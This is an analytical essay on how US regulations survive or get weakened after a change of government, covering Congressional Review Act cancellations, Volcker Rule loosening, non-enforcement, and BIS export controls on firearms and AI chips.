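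Complexity does not seem to explain which rules were cancelled. The methane rule was highly technical, with procedures for offsetting emissions at one site against those at another and for claiming exemptions. But the EPA rules on lead dust in homes and on replacing lead water pipes are also technical, and they survived. Both cancelled rules imposed costs on industrial companies, one of them through a charge that Democrats had created in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The Republican majority also used the Congressional Review Act that year against limits on oil leasing and vehicle emissions, so cancelling these rules fitted its priorities. The rule on lead water pipes was a worse target, because few politicians want to defend lead in drinking water.

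Two cases are weak evidence, and the 100 or so rules were not a random sample. During the lookback period, OIRA considered how likely Congress was to cancel a rule before letting it go ahead. Many of the riskiest rules were presumably finished earlier or never issued, so the low cancellation rate reflects OIRA's choices as well as Congress's. Revesz ran OIRA at the time, so he is in effect evaluating his own work, though the counts come from public records.

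The other 11 rules that Congress cancelled by the ordinary route had escaped this screening. Six had not gone through OIRA review, mostly because they came from independent financial regulators or were not considered significant. Advocacy groups had sued to make agencies issue the other five, and the resulting deadlines fell well inside the lookback period. Congress cancelled those rules, and the agencies now face limits on issuing anything similar. An advocate who sues for an AI safety rule could make the same mistake if the deadline falls inside the lookback period.

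Three of those five were Energy Department efficiency standards, for walk-in coolers, gas water heaters and commercial refrigerators. Federal law forbids the department to replace such standards with weaker ones. Revesz cited them as examples of late rules that a new administration could not repeal, even though they were due to take effect after the inauguration. Congress cancelled all three in 2025. It could do so because the ban on weaker standards applies only to the department, and Congress can override an earlier law by passing a new one.

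### Finishing by April

The surest protection against the Act is to submit a rule before the lookback period begins. Revesz compared the final year of the Biden administration with that of the three previous administrations whose party lost the White House. The table shows how many days before the inauguration OIRA finished reviewing each administration's final-year rules.

| Administration | Rules cleared in last year | January to April | May to September | October to January |
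|---|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2008 | 356 | 22% | 33% | 44% |
| Obama, 2016 | 350 | 17% | 34% | 48% |
| Trump, 2020 | 371 | 19% | 36% | 45% |
| Biden, 2024 | 341 | 52% | 17% | 31% |

All four administrations cleared similar numbers of rules, but Biden's OIRA cleared more than half of them by the end of April. It finished 81 reviews in April, more than three times as many as any of the others did in that month, and only four in May. EPA's vehicle emission standards cleared review in March and the power plant rule in April.

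Finishing a review does not protect a rule, because the agency still has to publish it and submit it to Congress. EPA issued limits on methane from oil and gas sites in December 2023, but the Federal Register did not publish them until March 2024. A similar delay later that year could have left rules open to cancellation, so OIRA worked with agencies to speed up the paperwork. All 81 April rules were in the Federal Register by 20 May, and the agencies had properly submitted every one to Congress by 2 August, two weeks before the lookback period began. The corresponding rules did not all reach Congress until 6 September in 2016 and 25 August in 2020. At that pace, some of Biden's April rules would have been open to cancellation.

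Agencies had to start early to meet the April target. EPA had planned to finish its rule on how it evaluates the risks of chemicals in November 2024, inside the lookback period, but moved it up to April. The median time from proposal to final rule was about 315 days for EPA's April rules, which Revesz describes as unusually long and complex, compared with 356 days for the corresponding rules in 2020 and 366 in 2016. EPA was able to work faster despite the technical difficulty, but this took planning well over a year before the election.

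The effort kept Congress from using the Act against any of the rules that OIRA had cleared by April, and even opponents acknowledged that the administration had protected its most important rules from the Act. But agencies could still repeal those rules by issuing new ones, and EPA has since repealed most of the power plant rule this way.

Because the rule was finished early, its supporters could still comment on the repeal and challenge EPA's reasons in court, and a later EPA was not barred from issuing similar rules. The methane charge rule had none of these protections because it was dated 18 November rather than before mid-August, so Congress could cancel it without giving reasons or facing court review.

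### AI rules and the new Congress

None of the 22 resolutions that Trump signed in 2025 concerned an AI rule. The Biden administration had put few binding requirements on AI developers that Congress could have cancelled. The Act covers only final agency rules, so it did not apply to Biden's executive order or to the Commerce Department's reporting rule, which was proposed but never finalized. The main candidate for cancellation was the AI Diffusion Rule, which was still recent enough in early 2025 for Congress to act on.

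Republicans in Congress had reasons to leave the rule to the Commerce Department. Seven of their senators asked the department to withdraw it, and the department could stop enforcing it without a vote in Congress. The Act's ban on similar rules may also have deterred them, since the new administration wanted to keep controlling chip exports and a resolution might have limited which rules BIS could issue next. If so, the rule's substance protected it from one method of removal, but that protection came from the new government's plans and not from the rule's length or technical detail.

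The November 2026 elections have made it much harder to cancel rules under the Congressional Review Act for the next two years. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). They can pass a disapproval resolution without Republican votes once the new Congress meets in January 2027. But Trump can veto it, and Democrats lack a veto-proof majority in either chamber (Dorf, 2026, *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?*). If every member voted, they would need about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican representatives to override him.

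Dorf thinks Republicans may join Democrats on a few matters now that Trump is weakened and in his last term. On most rules, though, Trump would probably veto any resolution Congress passed, as Biden did 11 times in 2023 and 2024. Such votes can still put members on record and force a president to defend an unpopular rule.

The lookback period applies at the end of every session, so the new Congress will be able to vote on rules that Trump's agencies issued in the last months of 2026, including the November BIS rule that rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule. If a resolution against that rule became law, the older text would return, because the rescission would be treated as if it had never happened. Trump would almost certainly veto such a resolution, and some Democrats may not want the old rule back either.

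The Act will become a serious threat again if the White House changes party in January 2029 and the new president's party holds both chambers. Congress could then cancel rules that Trump's agencies submitted after roughly August 2028. To avoid this, agencies will have to finish their rules in the spring, as Biden's agencies did. According to The Regulatory Review, a Democratic administration might also copy the methods of 2025 and ask GAO to classify older actions as rules. These could include AI policies that the Trump administration issued informally and never submitted to Congress.

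## Weakening a rule without repealing it: financial regulation

A government that lacks the votes to cancel a rule, or the time to repeal it, can weaken it instead. It can exempt some companies, raise the company size at which a duty applies, postpone a compliance date, side with the rule's challengers in court or stop enforcing the rule. These changes attract less attention than a repeal, and some need no new rulemaking.

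Many of the clearest examples come from the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2,300-page law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Congress left much of the detail to regulators, so banks could keep arguing over the rules long after the law passed. By September 2013, agencies had missed 61% of the 280 rulemaking deadlines that had passed, according to *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, a 2013 article by Patashnik and Zelizer on why some reforms last. In the first quarter of 2011 alone, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on the law.

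### The Volcker Rule since 2013

The Volcker Rule is named after Paul Volcker, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who thought banks should not speculate with their own money while the government insured their deposits. The rule, Section 619 of Dodd-Frank, bans this "proprietary trading" and also bars banks from owning or sponsoring hedge funds and private equity funds (Carpenter and Murphy, *The Volcker Rule*, 2014).

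The law still lets banks trade to serve customers. A bank may buy bonds because it expects a customer to want them later that day or because it expects the price to rise, and the two purchases look the same in its accounts. Regulators therefore needed tests to tell them apart, and those tests made the rule complicated. Volcker said in 2011 that he would have preferred a four-page bill.

Five agencies finished the regulation in December 2013. It covered a trade if the bank meant to resell quickly, if certain capital rules applied to the position, or if the bank was acting as a dealer. The agencies presumed that a bank meant to resell quickly if it held a position for fewer than 60 days. The law firm Gibson Dunn wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019) that this presumption was "rebuttable in theory, but not in fact". In its account, the definitions covered most of a bank's own trading, and the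 bank then had to find an exemption for it.

The loosening began before the presidency changed party. In December 2014 the Federal Reserve gave banks more time to sell their existing stakes in funds, and later extended the deadline again. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have repealed the Volcker Rule, but the Senate did not take it up. In 2018 Congress passed a narrower law, with votes from more than a dozen Democratic senators. It exempted firms with no more than $10 billion in assets if trading made up no more than 5% of the total (Federal Register, 2019). It also relaxed a restriction on banks sharing a name with a fund they advise. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Reform* explains that the restriction was meant to keep investors from assuming that the bank would rescue the fund.

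In 2018 the agencies proposed simplifying the rule by replacing its test of a trader's intentions with one based on accounting categories. Bankers complained that this would make the rule even more burdensome, according to American Banker's *Volcker 2.0 is said to face do-over after Wall Street complaints*. The agencies dropped the accounting test from the final version, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Finalized Changes to Volcker Rule* (2019) reports. Complexity did obstruct a new government here, because changing one definition would have had effects its officials did not want. But the delay was modest, and all five agencies had approved the amendments by October 2019, about 16 months after proposing them.

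| Provision | In the 2013 regulation | After the changes of 2018 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on proprietary trading | Covered banks of all sizes | Kept, except for small banks that trade little |
| Test based on capital rules | One of three tests | Kept; banks subject to it no longer apply the intent test |
| 60-day presumption | Positions held under 60 days presumed to be short-term trading | Dropped; positions held for 60 days or more presumed not to be |
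| Compliance duties | Heavier for larger banks | Full duties only from $20 billion in trading assets and liabilities; banks below $1 billion presumed to comply |
| Limits on fund investments | Covered most hedge and private equity funds | Kept, with new exclusions such as venture capital and credit funds |

The American Bankers Association welcomed the 2019 changes in the ABA Banking Journal (2019). Those changes removed duties from many banks but from much less of the trading, since the largest banks do most of it. The agencies also loosened the rule partly by adding to it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2019), which supervises national banks, listed new exclusions among the main changes, and the 2020 amendments added more for funds. Kawai and colleagues' kludge model would predict this when a government can reach its goal faster by adding provisions than by deleting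 them.

*Playing by the Volcker Rule*, a law review article, argues that under the 2020 exclusions banks could steer venture funds towards companies they hope to lend to, and could use credit funds to move risky loans beyond regulators' reach. The OCC went further on 2 December 2026, when it issued a letter on how national banks may take non-controlling stakes in venture capital funds and withdrew 2021 guidance on the subject. It warned that the Volcker Rule could still prohibit a particular investment, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues New Guidance on National Bank Investments in Venture Capital Funds* (2026).

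The rule is still in force thirteen years after the agencies finished it. Its core has survived because it is a statutory ban, which only Congress can remove. Most of the loosening has happened in the regulation's technical detail.

### Raising a threshold

Size thresholds are especially easy to change because lawmakers can replace the number without amending any other provision. Dodd-Frank required stricter supervision for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The 2018 law raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how to treat banks in between. Silicon Valley Bank was in that range, with about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers and its own supervisors, and also found that the looser approach after 2018 had lowered standards and increased complexity.

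Trump's second-term regulators have returned to the same kind of change. In June 2026 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, proposed raising a threshold for resolution planning from $50 billion to $100 billion, according to Forvis Mazars' *FINREG Focus* (2026). Resolution plans help the government wind up a failed bank. Several proposed or final rules since 2025 would together reduce the capital that banks must hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026). Capital is shareholder funding that absorbs losses before depositors or the government have to.

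### A repeal inside a spending bill

Section 716 of Dodd-Frank, called the swaps push-out, would have made banks move some of their swaps trading into separate companies without government support. Swaps are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower defaults. Patashnik and Zelizer noted in 2013 that large banks were preparing to separate these businesses while bills in Congress would have removed the requirement. The House passed one of those bills that October, after *The New York Times* had reported that Citigroup lobbyists wrote most of it.

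The Senate did not act on the bill, so in December 2014 supporters of repeal put similar language into a spending bill of about 1,600 pages that Congress had to pass to keep the government open. President Obama signed it, and only a narrow group of swaps remained subject to the push-out requirement, which had not yet taken full effect.

The provision's obscurity helped its opponents, because few voters knew what a swap was and a member of Congress who accepted the repeal risked little at home. Senator Elizabeth Warren still attacked the repeal on the Senate floor, and it became the best-known part of the spending bill. It passed anyway because rejecting the bill risked a government shutdown. The provision also had little support among officials, since Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had opposed it in 2010. A complicated provision with committed supporters might have fared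 better.

### Declining to defend a rule in court

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted its climate disclosure rule in March 2024 in a release of nearly 900 pages. The rule would have required public companies to report on nine items on subjects such as governance, risk management, climate targets and greenhouse gas emissions (Venable, *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). Opponents sued at once, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 until the courts had reviewed it.

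In March 2025, under new leadership, the Commission voted to stop defending the rule but did not start a repeal. In July it asked the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, to decide whether the rule was lawful, although a majority of commissioners had already said they thought it was unlawful, according to Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program. A ruling against the rule would have spared the SEC the work of repealing it and could have stopped a later Commission from adopting a similar one.

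The court refused. A group of Democratic-led states had joined the case to defend the rule, and in September 2025 the judges put the lawsuit on hold until the SEC either defended the rule or reconsidered it through notice and comment. In May 2026 the SEC told the court that it still did not intend to defend the rule (DLA Piper, 2026), and later that month it proposed a full repeal. The SEC (2026) called the rule a "dramatic overreach" of its authority and, separately, bad policy. Comments closed on 3 August, and the SEC had apparently not finished the repeal by early December.

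Legal procedure kept the rule's text in place for more than two and a half years, but no company had to disclose anything under it. The rule's detail also became an argument against it. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026) quotes a description of the required disclosures as "highly specific and granular". Chemnick's *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures* (2026) reports that the managers asked the SEC to keep the rule because the information is not always available elsewhere. West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission* reports that a coalition of state financial officers praised the repeal plan, which would save companies an estimated $7.9 billion. Because the rule had never taken effect, companies had not yet spent most of that money and had little investment to protect.

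An agency can end a rule faster if it settles with the challengers and the judge agrees. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Dodd-Frank created, capped most late fees at large credit card issuers at $8. Banking groups sued. In April 2025 the CFPB joined them in asking a federal court in Texas to strike the cap down as unlawful, and the judge did so that month. The cap was much simpler than the climate rule and ended much sooner, but different courts heard the two cases and the agencies differed in how far they went to help the challengers. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the effect of complexity.

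### Declining to enforce

The CFPB's 2017 rule on payday loans shows how a rule can survive every formal challenge and still have little effect. Payday loans are small, expensive loans that borrowers usually repay from their next pay cheque. The Bureau issued the rule in a document of more than 1,600 pages. Its most demanding part required lenders to check whether borrowers could afford to repay. Another part barred a lender from trying again to take money from a borrower's account after two failed attempts in a row, unless the borrower gave fresh permission.

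In 2020 the first Trump administration repealed the affordability checks through notice and comment, arguing that the evidence for them was too weak, but kept the limit on withdrawals. Both parts had the same legal form and came from the same agency on the same day, so this is a closer comparison than most. The administration repealed the more complicated part, but that part also threatened lenders' income most, so the cost to lenders may explain the difference better than complexity does.

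The limit on withdrawals then survived a lawsuit that reached the Supreme Court, where lenders argued that the CFPB's funding was unconstitutional and lost in 2024. Lenders had to comply from 30 March 2025, but two days before that date the CFPB announced that it would not prioritize enforcing those provisions. About six weeks later, the Commerce Department acted on the AI Diffusion Rule about as close to its compliance date.

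Courts review the repeal of a rule under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, but they offer little help when an agency stops enforcing the rule instead. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce. It left open challenges to a general policy so extreme that the agency has in effect abandoned its legal duties, but such cases are hard to win.

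Congress tried to protect the CFPB from political pressure by funding it through the Federal Reserve, so that later Congresses could not cut its funding through the annual budget. Patashnik and Zelizer thought this design gave the Bureau a chance to build a reputation of its own. But in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will. Trump did so in February 2025, and the acting director soon told staff to stop most of their work, which the funding arrangement did not prevent.

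Complexity probably makes non-enforcement easier to hide. A borrower can count failed withdrawals and complain to a state attorney general, who can enforce many of the CFPB's rules. The public cannot easily tell whether a bank's traders are following the Volcker Rule, because it cannot see the trading records that examiners use. Patashnik and Zelizer describe a related tactic in which Republicans in Congress weakened enforcement in a way "largely invisible to the public" by refusing to increase regulators' budgets significantly. Rules that need many skilled examiners are the most exposed to this kind of budget pressure.

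Non-enforcement is easy to reverse. A later administration can start enforcing the rule again without writing a new one, and may be able to punish some violations that happened in the meantime. Cautious companies may therefore keep complying. A repeal would give them more security, so some may press for one even after enforcement has stopped.

### When companies defend a rule

EPA's 2012 limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants are the best-known case of an industry asking to keep a rule it had once fought. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* that the agency should have considered costs before deciding it was appropriate to regulate these emissions. Revesz points out that the Court also said no regulation is appropriate if it does significantly more harm than good. But the limits had stayed in force during the lawsuit, and by the time of the ruling most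 plants had installed the equipment to comply or were about to.

In July 2018, when the Trump administration was reconsidering the policy, the main associations of electric utilities asked EPA to leave the limits in place, saying the industry had already spent more than $18 billion to comply. Repeal would not have returned that money, and it might have made it harder for some utilities to recover the cost from customers, since state regulators could ask why customers should pay for equipment that no law required. Some coal producers wanted the limits gone because they had not bought the equipment and had lost sales when utilities closed older plants.

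In 2020 EPA withdrew its finding that the regulation was appropriate and necessary but kept the limits. This removed the limits' legal foundation, and a coal company promptly sued to have them struck down. The Biden administration restored the finding in 2023, before the challenge had succeeded.

In 2024 the Biden administration tightened the same rule's limits, with compliance due in 2027. In April 2025 Trump used a clause in the Clean Air Act to exempt nearly 70 coal plants from the tighter limits for two years, after EPA had invited companies to apply by email. EPA then repealed the tighter limits in February 2026 and kept most of the 2012 ones. The two sets of limits were similarly technical, but companies had already paid to meet the older set, while most of the cost of meeting the newer one was still to come. The tightening was also smaller and more recent, which made it an easier target,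 but the outcome fits the view that money already spent protects a rule better than its technical content does.

### Spending and adaptation

Patashnik and Zelizer would add that spending alone is not enough. They argue that a reform lasts when it changes the politics around it by giving groups resources, changing how people see their own interests, and building government bodies able to carry it out. For economic reforms, they ask whether companies have adapted in ways that would be expensive to reverse. Their example is airline deregulation in the late 1970s. Airlines that could not compete merged or failed, Congress abolished the agency that had protected them, and soon few remaining companies wanted the old system back.

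Banks had spent heavily on Dodd-Frank by 2013, but Patashnik and Zelizer found little sign that it had changed how the industry worked. They expected banks to seek a weaker law with looser limits on their most profitable investments rather than a full repeal, which would create more uncertainty. The Volcker Rule's later history fits that forecast. Several large banks had closed their separate proprietary trading desks by the time the regulation was finished, so they had less reason to fight the ban itself, but they kept lobbying over definitions and reporting, where each concession saved them money every year.

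This suggests that companies have a more lasting reason to oppose rules with recurring compliance costs than rules with one-time costs. A power plant's filter is mostly a one-time expense, so its owner gains little from repeal once the filter is installed. A bank must keep paying staff to classify trades and file reports, so it has a reason to seek relief for as long as the rule exists. An AI rule built around continuing paperwork would probably create recurring costs, while one that required developers to build secure facilities would create more one-time costs.

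Patashnik and Zelizer also give reasons to think complexity weakens support for a reform. They argue that the Affordable Care Act was hard to explain because it treated different groups in different ways at different times, so people who benefited might not realise it. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, and charged richer members a premium that rose with their income tax. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum of $800. Support collapsed even among poorer members who stood to gain, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. Patashnik and Zelizer's article is a synthesis with a few case studies, and they do not claim to have tested the theory rigorously. The Affordable Care Act has also survived several repeal attempts despite its complexity.

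### Why adjustable parts are easy to loosen

Entanglement can deter a government from deleting a provision, but it does much less to stop the government from adjusting one. Officials raised the Volcker Rule's thresholds without having to dismantle the rule. A successor government can separately change each definition, exemption, deadline and reporting duty in industry's favor, and each change is usually too small to attract much opposition. Patashnik and Zelizer describe a similar pattern with the Tax Reform Act of 1986. Congress removed many tax breaks in the name of simplicity, then added new ones over the following years until little of that principle remained.

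A simple ban has fewer parts that a later government could loosen, but it may be too crude to pass or to work. Volcker's four-page bill would still have needed someone to decide when a trade served a customer. If a safety rule has to contain numbers, its drafters can at least choose which ones a later government may change on its own. A computing threshold for AI developers, such as the 10^26 operations in Biden's order, should not be fixed permanently because it needs to change as the technology does. But an agency free to update the threshold could also raise it until it covered no developer.

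## Export controls: rules that can change without notice and comment

US controls on AI chips depend on a computing threshold, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can change without inviting comments or defending its reasons in court. Export rules are as technical as most environmental rules, but they lack many of the procedures that make environmental rules slow to repeal. If complexity alone protects rules, it should protect export rules too.

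### How a control works

BIS's Export Administration Regulations cover exports from the United States and much of what happens to American technology afterwards. An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a five-character classification number. The most advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, computers containing them under 4A090, and certain semi-automatic rifles under 0A506. The entry gives the reasons for control, such as regional stability, and the exporter checks them against the destination. BIS groups countries for this purpose, and Country Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia.

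If the product and destination together require a licence, the exporter may still qualify for a licence exception. One exception covers low-value shipments, and another lets a traveller take up to three firearms abroad as baggage. Conversely, end-use and end-user controls can require a licence for a sale that would otherwise need none, because of who the buyer is or how they will use the product.

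The regulations also tell officials how to treat each licence application. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse it, while under case-by-case review they may approve it. This review policy is separate from the licence requirement, so a government can keep the requirement and still allow the product to be exported.

For AI chips, the main test is total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's peak computing speed:

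TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip from 2023, can perform 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by a data-centre services company, gives the result:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Since late 2023, the top tier of entry 3A090 has covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A second test covers smaller chips with high computing power for their area. The H200's TPP is more than three times the threshold, so Nvidia needs a licence to sell it in China. If BIS raised the threshold to 16,000 and dropped the second test, the H200 would leave the top tier.

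### The exemption in the 2018 Act

Congress gave BIS its present powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1762(a) of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts BIS's work under the Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. The exemption covers section 553, which requires notice and comment and a delay before a rule takes effect, and sections 701 to 706, which let people challenge an agency in court and contain the arbitrary-and-capricious test.

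The Export Administration Act of 1979 had nearly the same exemption as the 2018 Act, and the National Academies noted that the 1979 law was the only major export control statute to exempt the Commerce Department's actions from this kind of court review. But according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, the 1979 law also stated Congress's intent that, where practicable, the department should propose export rules and take comments before they took effect. Section 1762 has no such statement, though a different section of the 2018 Act requires the government to take comments when it identifies "emerging and foundational" technologies to control.

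The exemption has other limits:

- Its two stated exceptions concern penalties, so a company that BIS wants to fine can still have a formal hearing.
- The president must notify one committee in each chamber of Congress before amending the regulations and explain why, though neither committee can block the change.
- Courts can still hear claims that BIS violated the constitution or exceeded its statutory powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit ruled against a Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, that was trying to get off a BIS blacklist. The court held that the company could not sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and was unlikely to show that BIS had exceeded its powers.
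- The Congressional Review Act still applies. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, Senator Elizabeth Warren used that opening in November 2025, when she asked GAO whether the press release announcing the end of the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule.

A long technical record may persuade officials to keep an export control. But if they remove it, its supporters cannot ask a judge whether the agency gave adequate reasons, as they could with an EPA rule.

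BIS can also reverse its own rules quickly. On 30 September 2025 it extended its controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025), a single final rule, suspended that extension for a year from 10 November, less than six weeks later (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension came soon after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea.

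### Firearms, 2020 to 2025

Detailed export rules can change when the parties disagree about their purpose, as the rules for firearms did. Until March 2020 the State Department licensed exports of most firearms under its stricter rules for military equipment. The first Trump administration moved licensing for many of them to the Commerce Department, which already controlled exports of long-barrelled shotguns. BIS still required a licence for most exports to most countries.

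The Biden administration left firearms exports under the Commerce Department and tightened the rules. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on 30 April 2024 that took effect a month later. It cut the normal life of a licence from four years to one, required purchase orders with certain applications, and created four new classification numbers, mainly for semi-automatic weapons and their parts. BIS later said in a press release that the rule had set a presumption of denial for civilian firearms exports to 36 countries.

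The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rescinded almost all of this on 30 September 2025, sixteen months after the rule took effect. In *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025), it said it was restoring controls to where they stood at the end of Trump's first term. BIS ended the one-year licences, the purchase order requirement and a requirement to notify Congress about some sales of semi-automatic weapons. Most applicants also no longer had to upload import permits or identity documents, according to *BIS Rescinds Biden-Era Firearms Export Rule* (2025).

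The 2024 rule's complexity did not protect it and gave its opponents something to complain about. BIS had received nearly 13,000 comments on the rule, 399 of them unique, and some called it unnecessarily complex. BIS answered the comments at length, although the statute did not require it to, and said it had reviewed the complexity of the requirements and reduced or removed the burdens. Supporters had argued that the rule would help keep American guns from traffickers and human rights abusers. If this had been an ordinary repeal, they could have asked a court whether BIS had dealt adequately with that argument.

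BIS kept the new classification numbers, which were among the most technical parts of the rule, because they helped it track exports and meet its reporting obligations. It also reasoned that exporters had already paid to reclassify their products and reversing the change could cost them more. One-year licences and extra documents, by contrast, would have cost exporters money with every application. EPA's 2012 mercury limits probably survived for a similar reason.

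The 2020 transfer also lasted. Reversing it would have meant rewriting two departments' control lists, and the Biden administration instead tightened the rules at the Commerce Department. This fits the kludge model, but the administration may simply have been content to leave licensing there. The transfer's survival is the best evidence for the complexity claim in the firearms case, though it is not very strong.

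### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS first required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The original test counted the speed of the links between chips as well as computing power, so Nvidia made versions with slower links for Chinese customers. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link-speed test with the one for densely packed chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that the new rule kept the China-wide licence requirement and took effect on 17 November. The rule also required licences for exports to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries.

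These requirements were still in force in December 2026, nearly two years into Trump's second term. What China could buy under them changed repeatedly, and most of the changes did not require a new regulation.

| Date | Decision | How the government made it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | Notice to the company |
| July 2025 | Nvidia can resume H20 sales | Assurance to the company |
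| 8 December 2025 | China may buy the H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government | Announcement by Trump |
| 15 January 2026 | BIS will review H200 applications case by case | Final rule without prior comment |
| 31 May 2026 | Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need licences | Guidance |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences required for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies significant remote computing | Interim final rule |

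Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with the limits on exports to China. The Trump administration then required a licence for it, which Steptoe, a law firm, cited as a sign that the administration would keep strong controls. Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the requirement lasted only three months. The same administration made both decisions, so a change of president cannot explain the reversal.

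The H200 decision went further because that chip is far above the threshold. Trump announced it in December 2025 after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and called the 25% payment a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). An article on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analyses, dates the announcement to 8 December and says it also covered AMD's competing MI325X chip. BIS turned the announcement into a regulation in just over five weeks.

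The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement but changed the review policy. Applications to export chips to China can now get case-by-case review if the chips have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well inside both limits, but the MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, only 1% below the limit. BIS presumably chose the TPP limit to fit a chip that Trump had already decided to allow. Setting a threshold just above a particular product doesn't take the expertise needed to choose one on technical grounds.

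The rule fills six pages of the Federal Register and took effect on the day BIS published it. In the preamble, BIS briefly justifies the change as a way to secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. BIS does not explain why it had previously presumed that such exports should be refused, or what had changed. An agency without BIS's exemption would have struggled to defend that omission in court.

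The rule also made the regulations more complicated. Applicants must make nine certifications, including that sales to China will not delay American orders. Exports of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. Some of these conditions limit the policy's risks, but the added text loosened the control overall.

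Few H200s reached China even so. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries in August, although each was understood to have a US licence for up to 100,000 chips (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November chips were piling up in Hong Kong because the Chinese government was holding back approvals, and Nvidia said it had stopped selling them to China (Stanciuc, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, 2026). So China's own policy limited the trade at least as much as the American rule did.

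### An unintended gap

Entanglement did affect the chip controls, but it worked against a restriction the new government wanted to keep. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had moved the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries into a different section of the regulations, as part of a new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule that May, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement still applied to the most powerful chips. Holland & Knight (2026) traces the confusion to this move.

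An anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on 29 May 2026. Two days later, on a Sunday, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which said that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed. BIS was therefore enforcing the same paragraph against Chinese-owned buyers but not others. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disagreed about whether the policy had left a gap and whether companies had used it to send Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore.

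Tying a new rule to an older one may make officials hesitate to delete the new one. But if they stop enforcing it without studying the connections, they can weaken the older rule by accident, a risk missing from the usual claim about entanglement.

### Why the chip controls lasted

The firearms rule and the October 2023 chip rule are fairly comparable. BIS issued both as interim final rules about six months apart, both were technical, industry opposed parts of both, and the same administration inherited them. Republicans saw the firearms rule as a burden on gun makers and the chip rule as a way to slow China's military and AI development. BIS removed nearly all of the firearms rule and kept the main requirements of the chip rule. Two rules cannot settle the matter, but political support explains the difference much better than complexity does. The Diffusion Rule also fared worse than the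 2022 and 2023 controls it built on, though it was more elaborate.

Complexity may still have influenced how officials changed the rules. Revising one paragraph on review policy, with a few matching edits elsewhere, was easier for BIS than designing a new system for chip exports. Amending the rules also fit the agency's habits. Morrison Foerster describes a long-term expansion of chip controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", and career staff who have spent years on these rules probably prefer to amend them. But staff habits did not determine who got licences. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, and Stanciuc adds that he sometimes told them to approve exports over other departments' objections.

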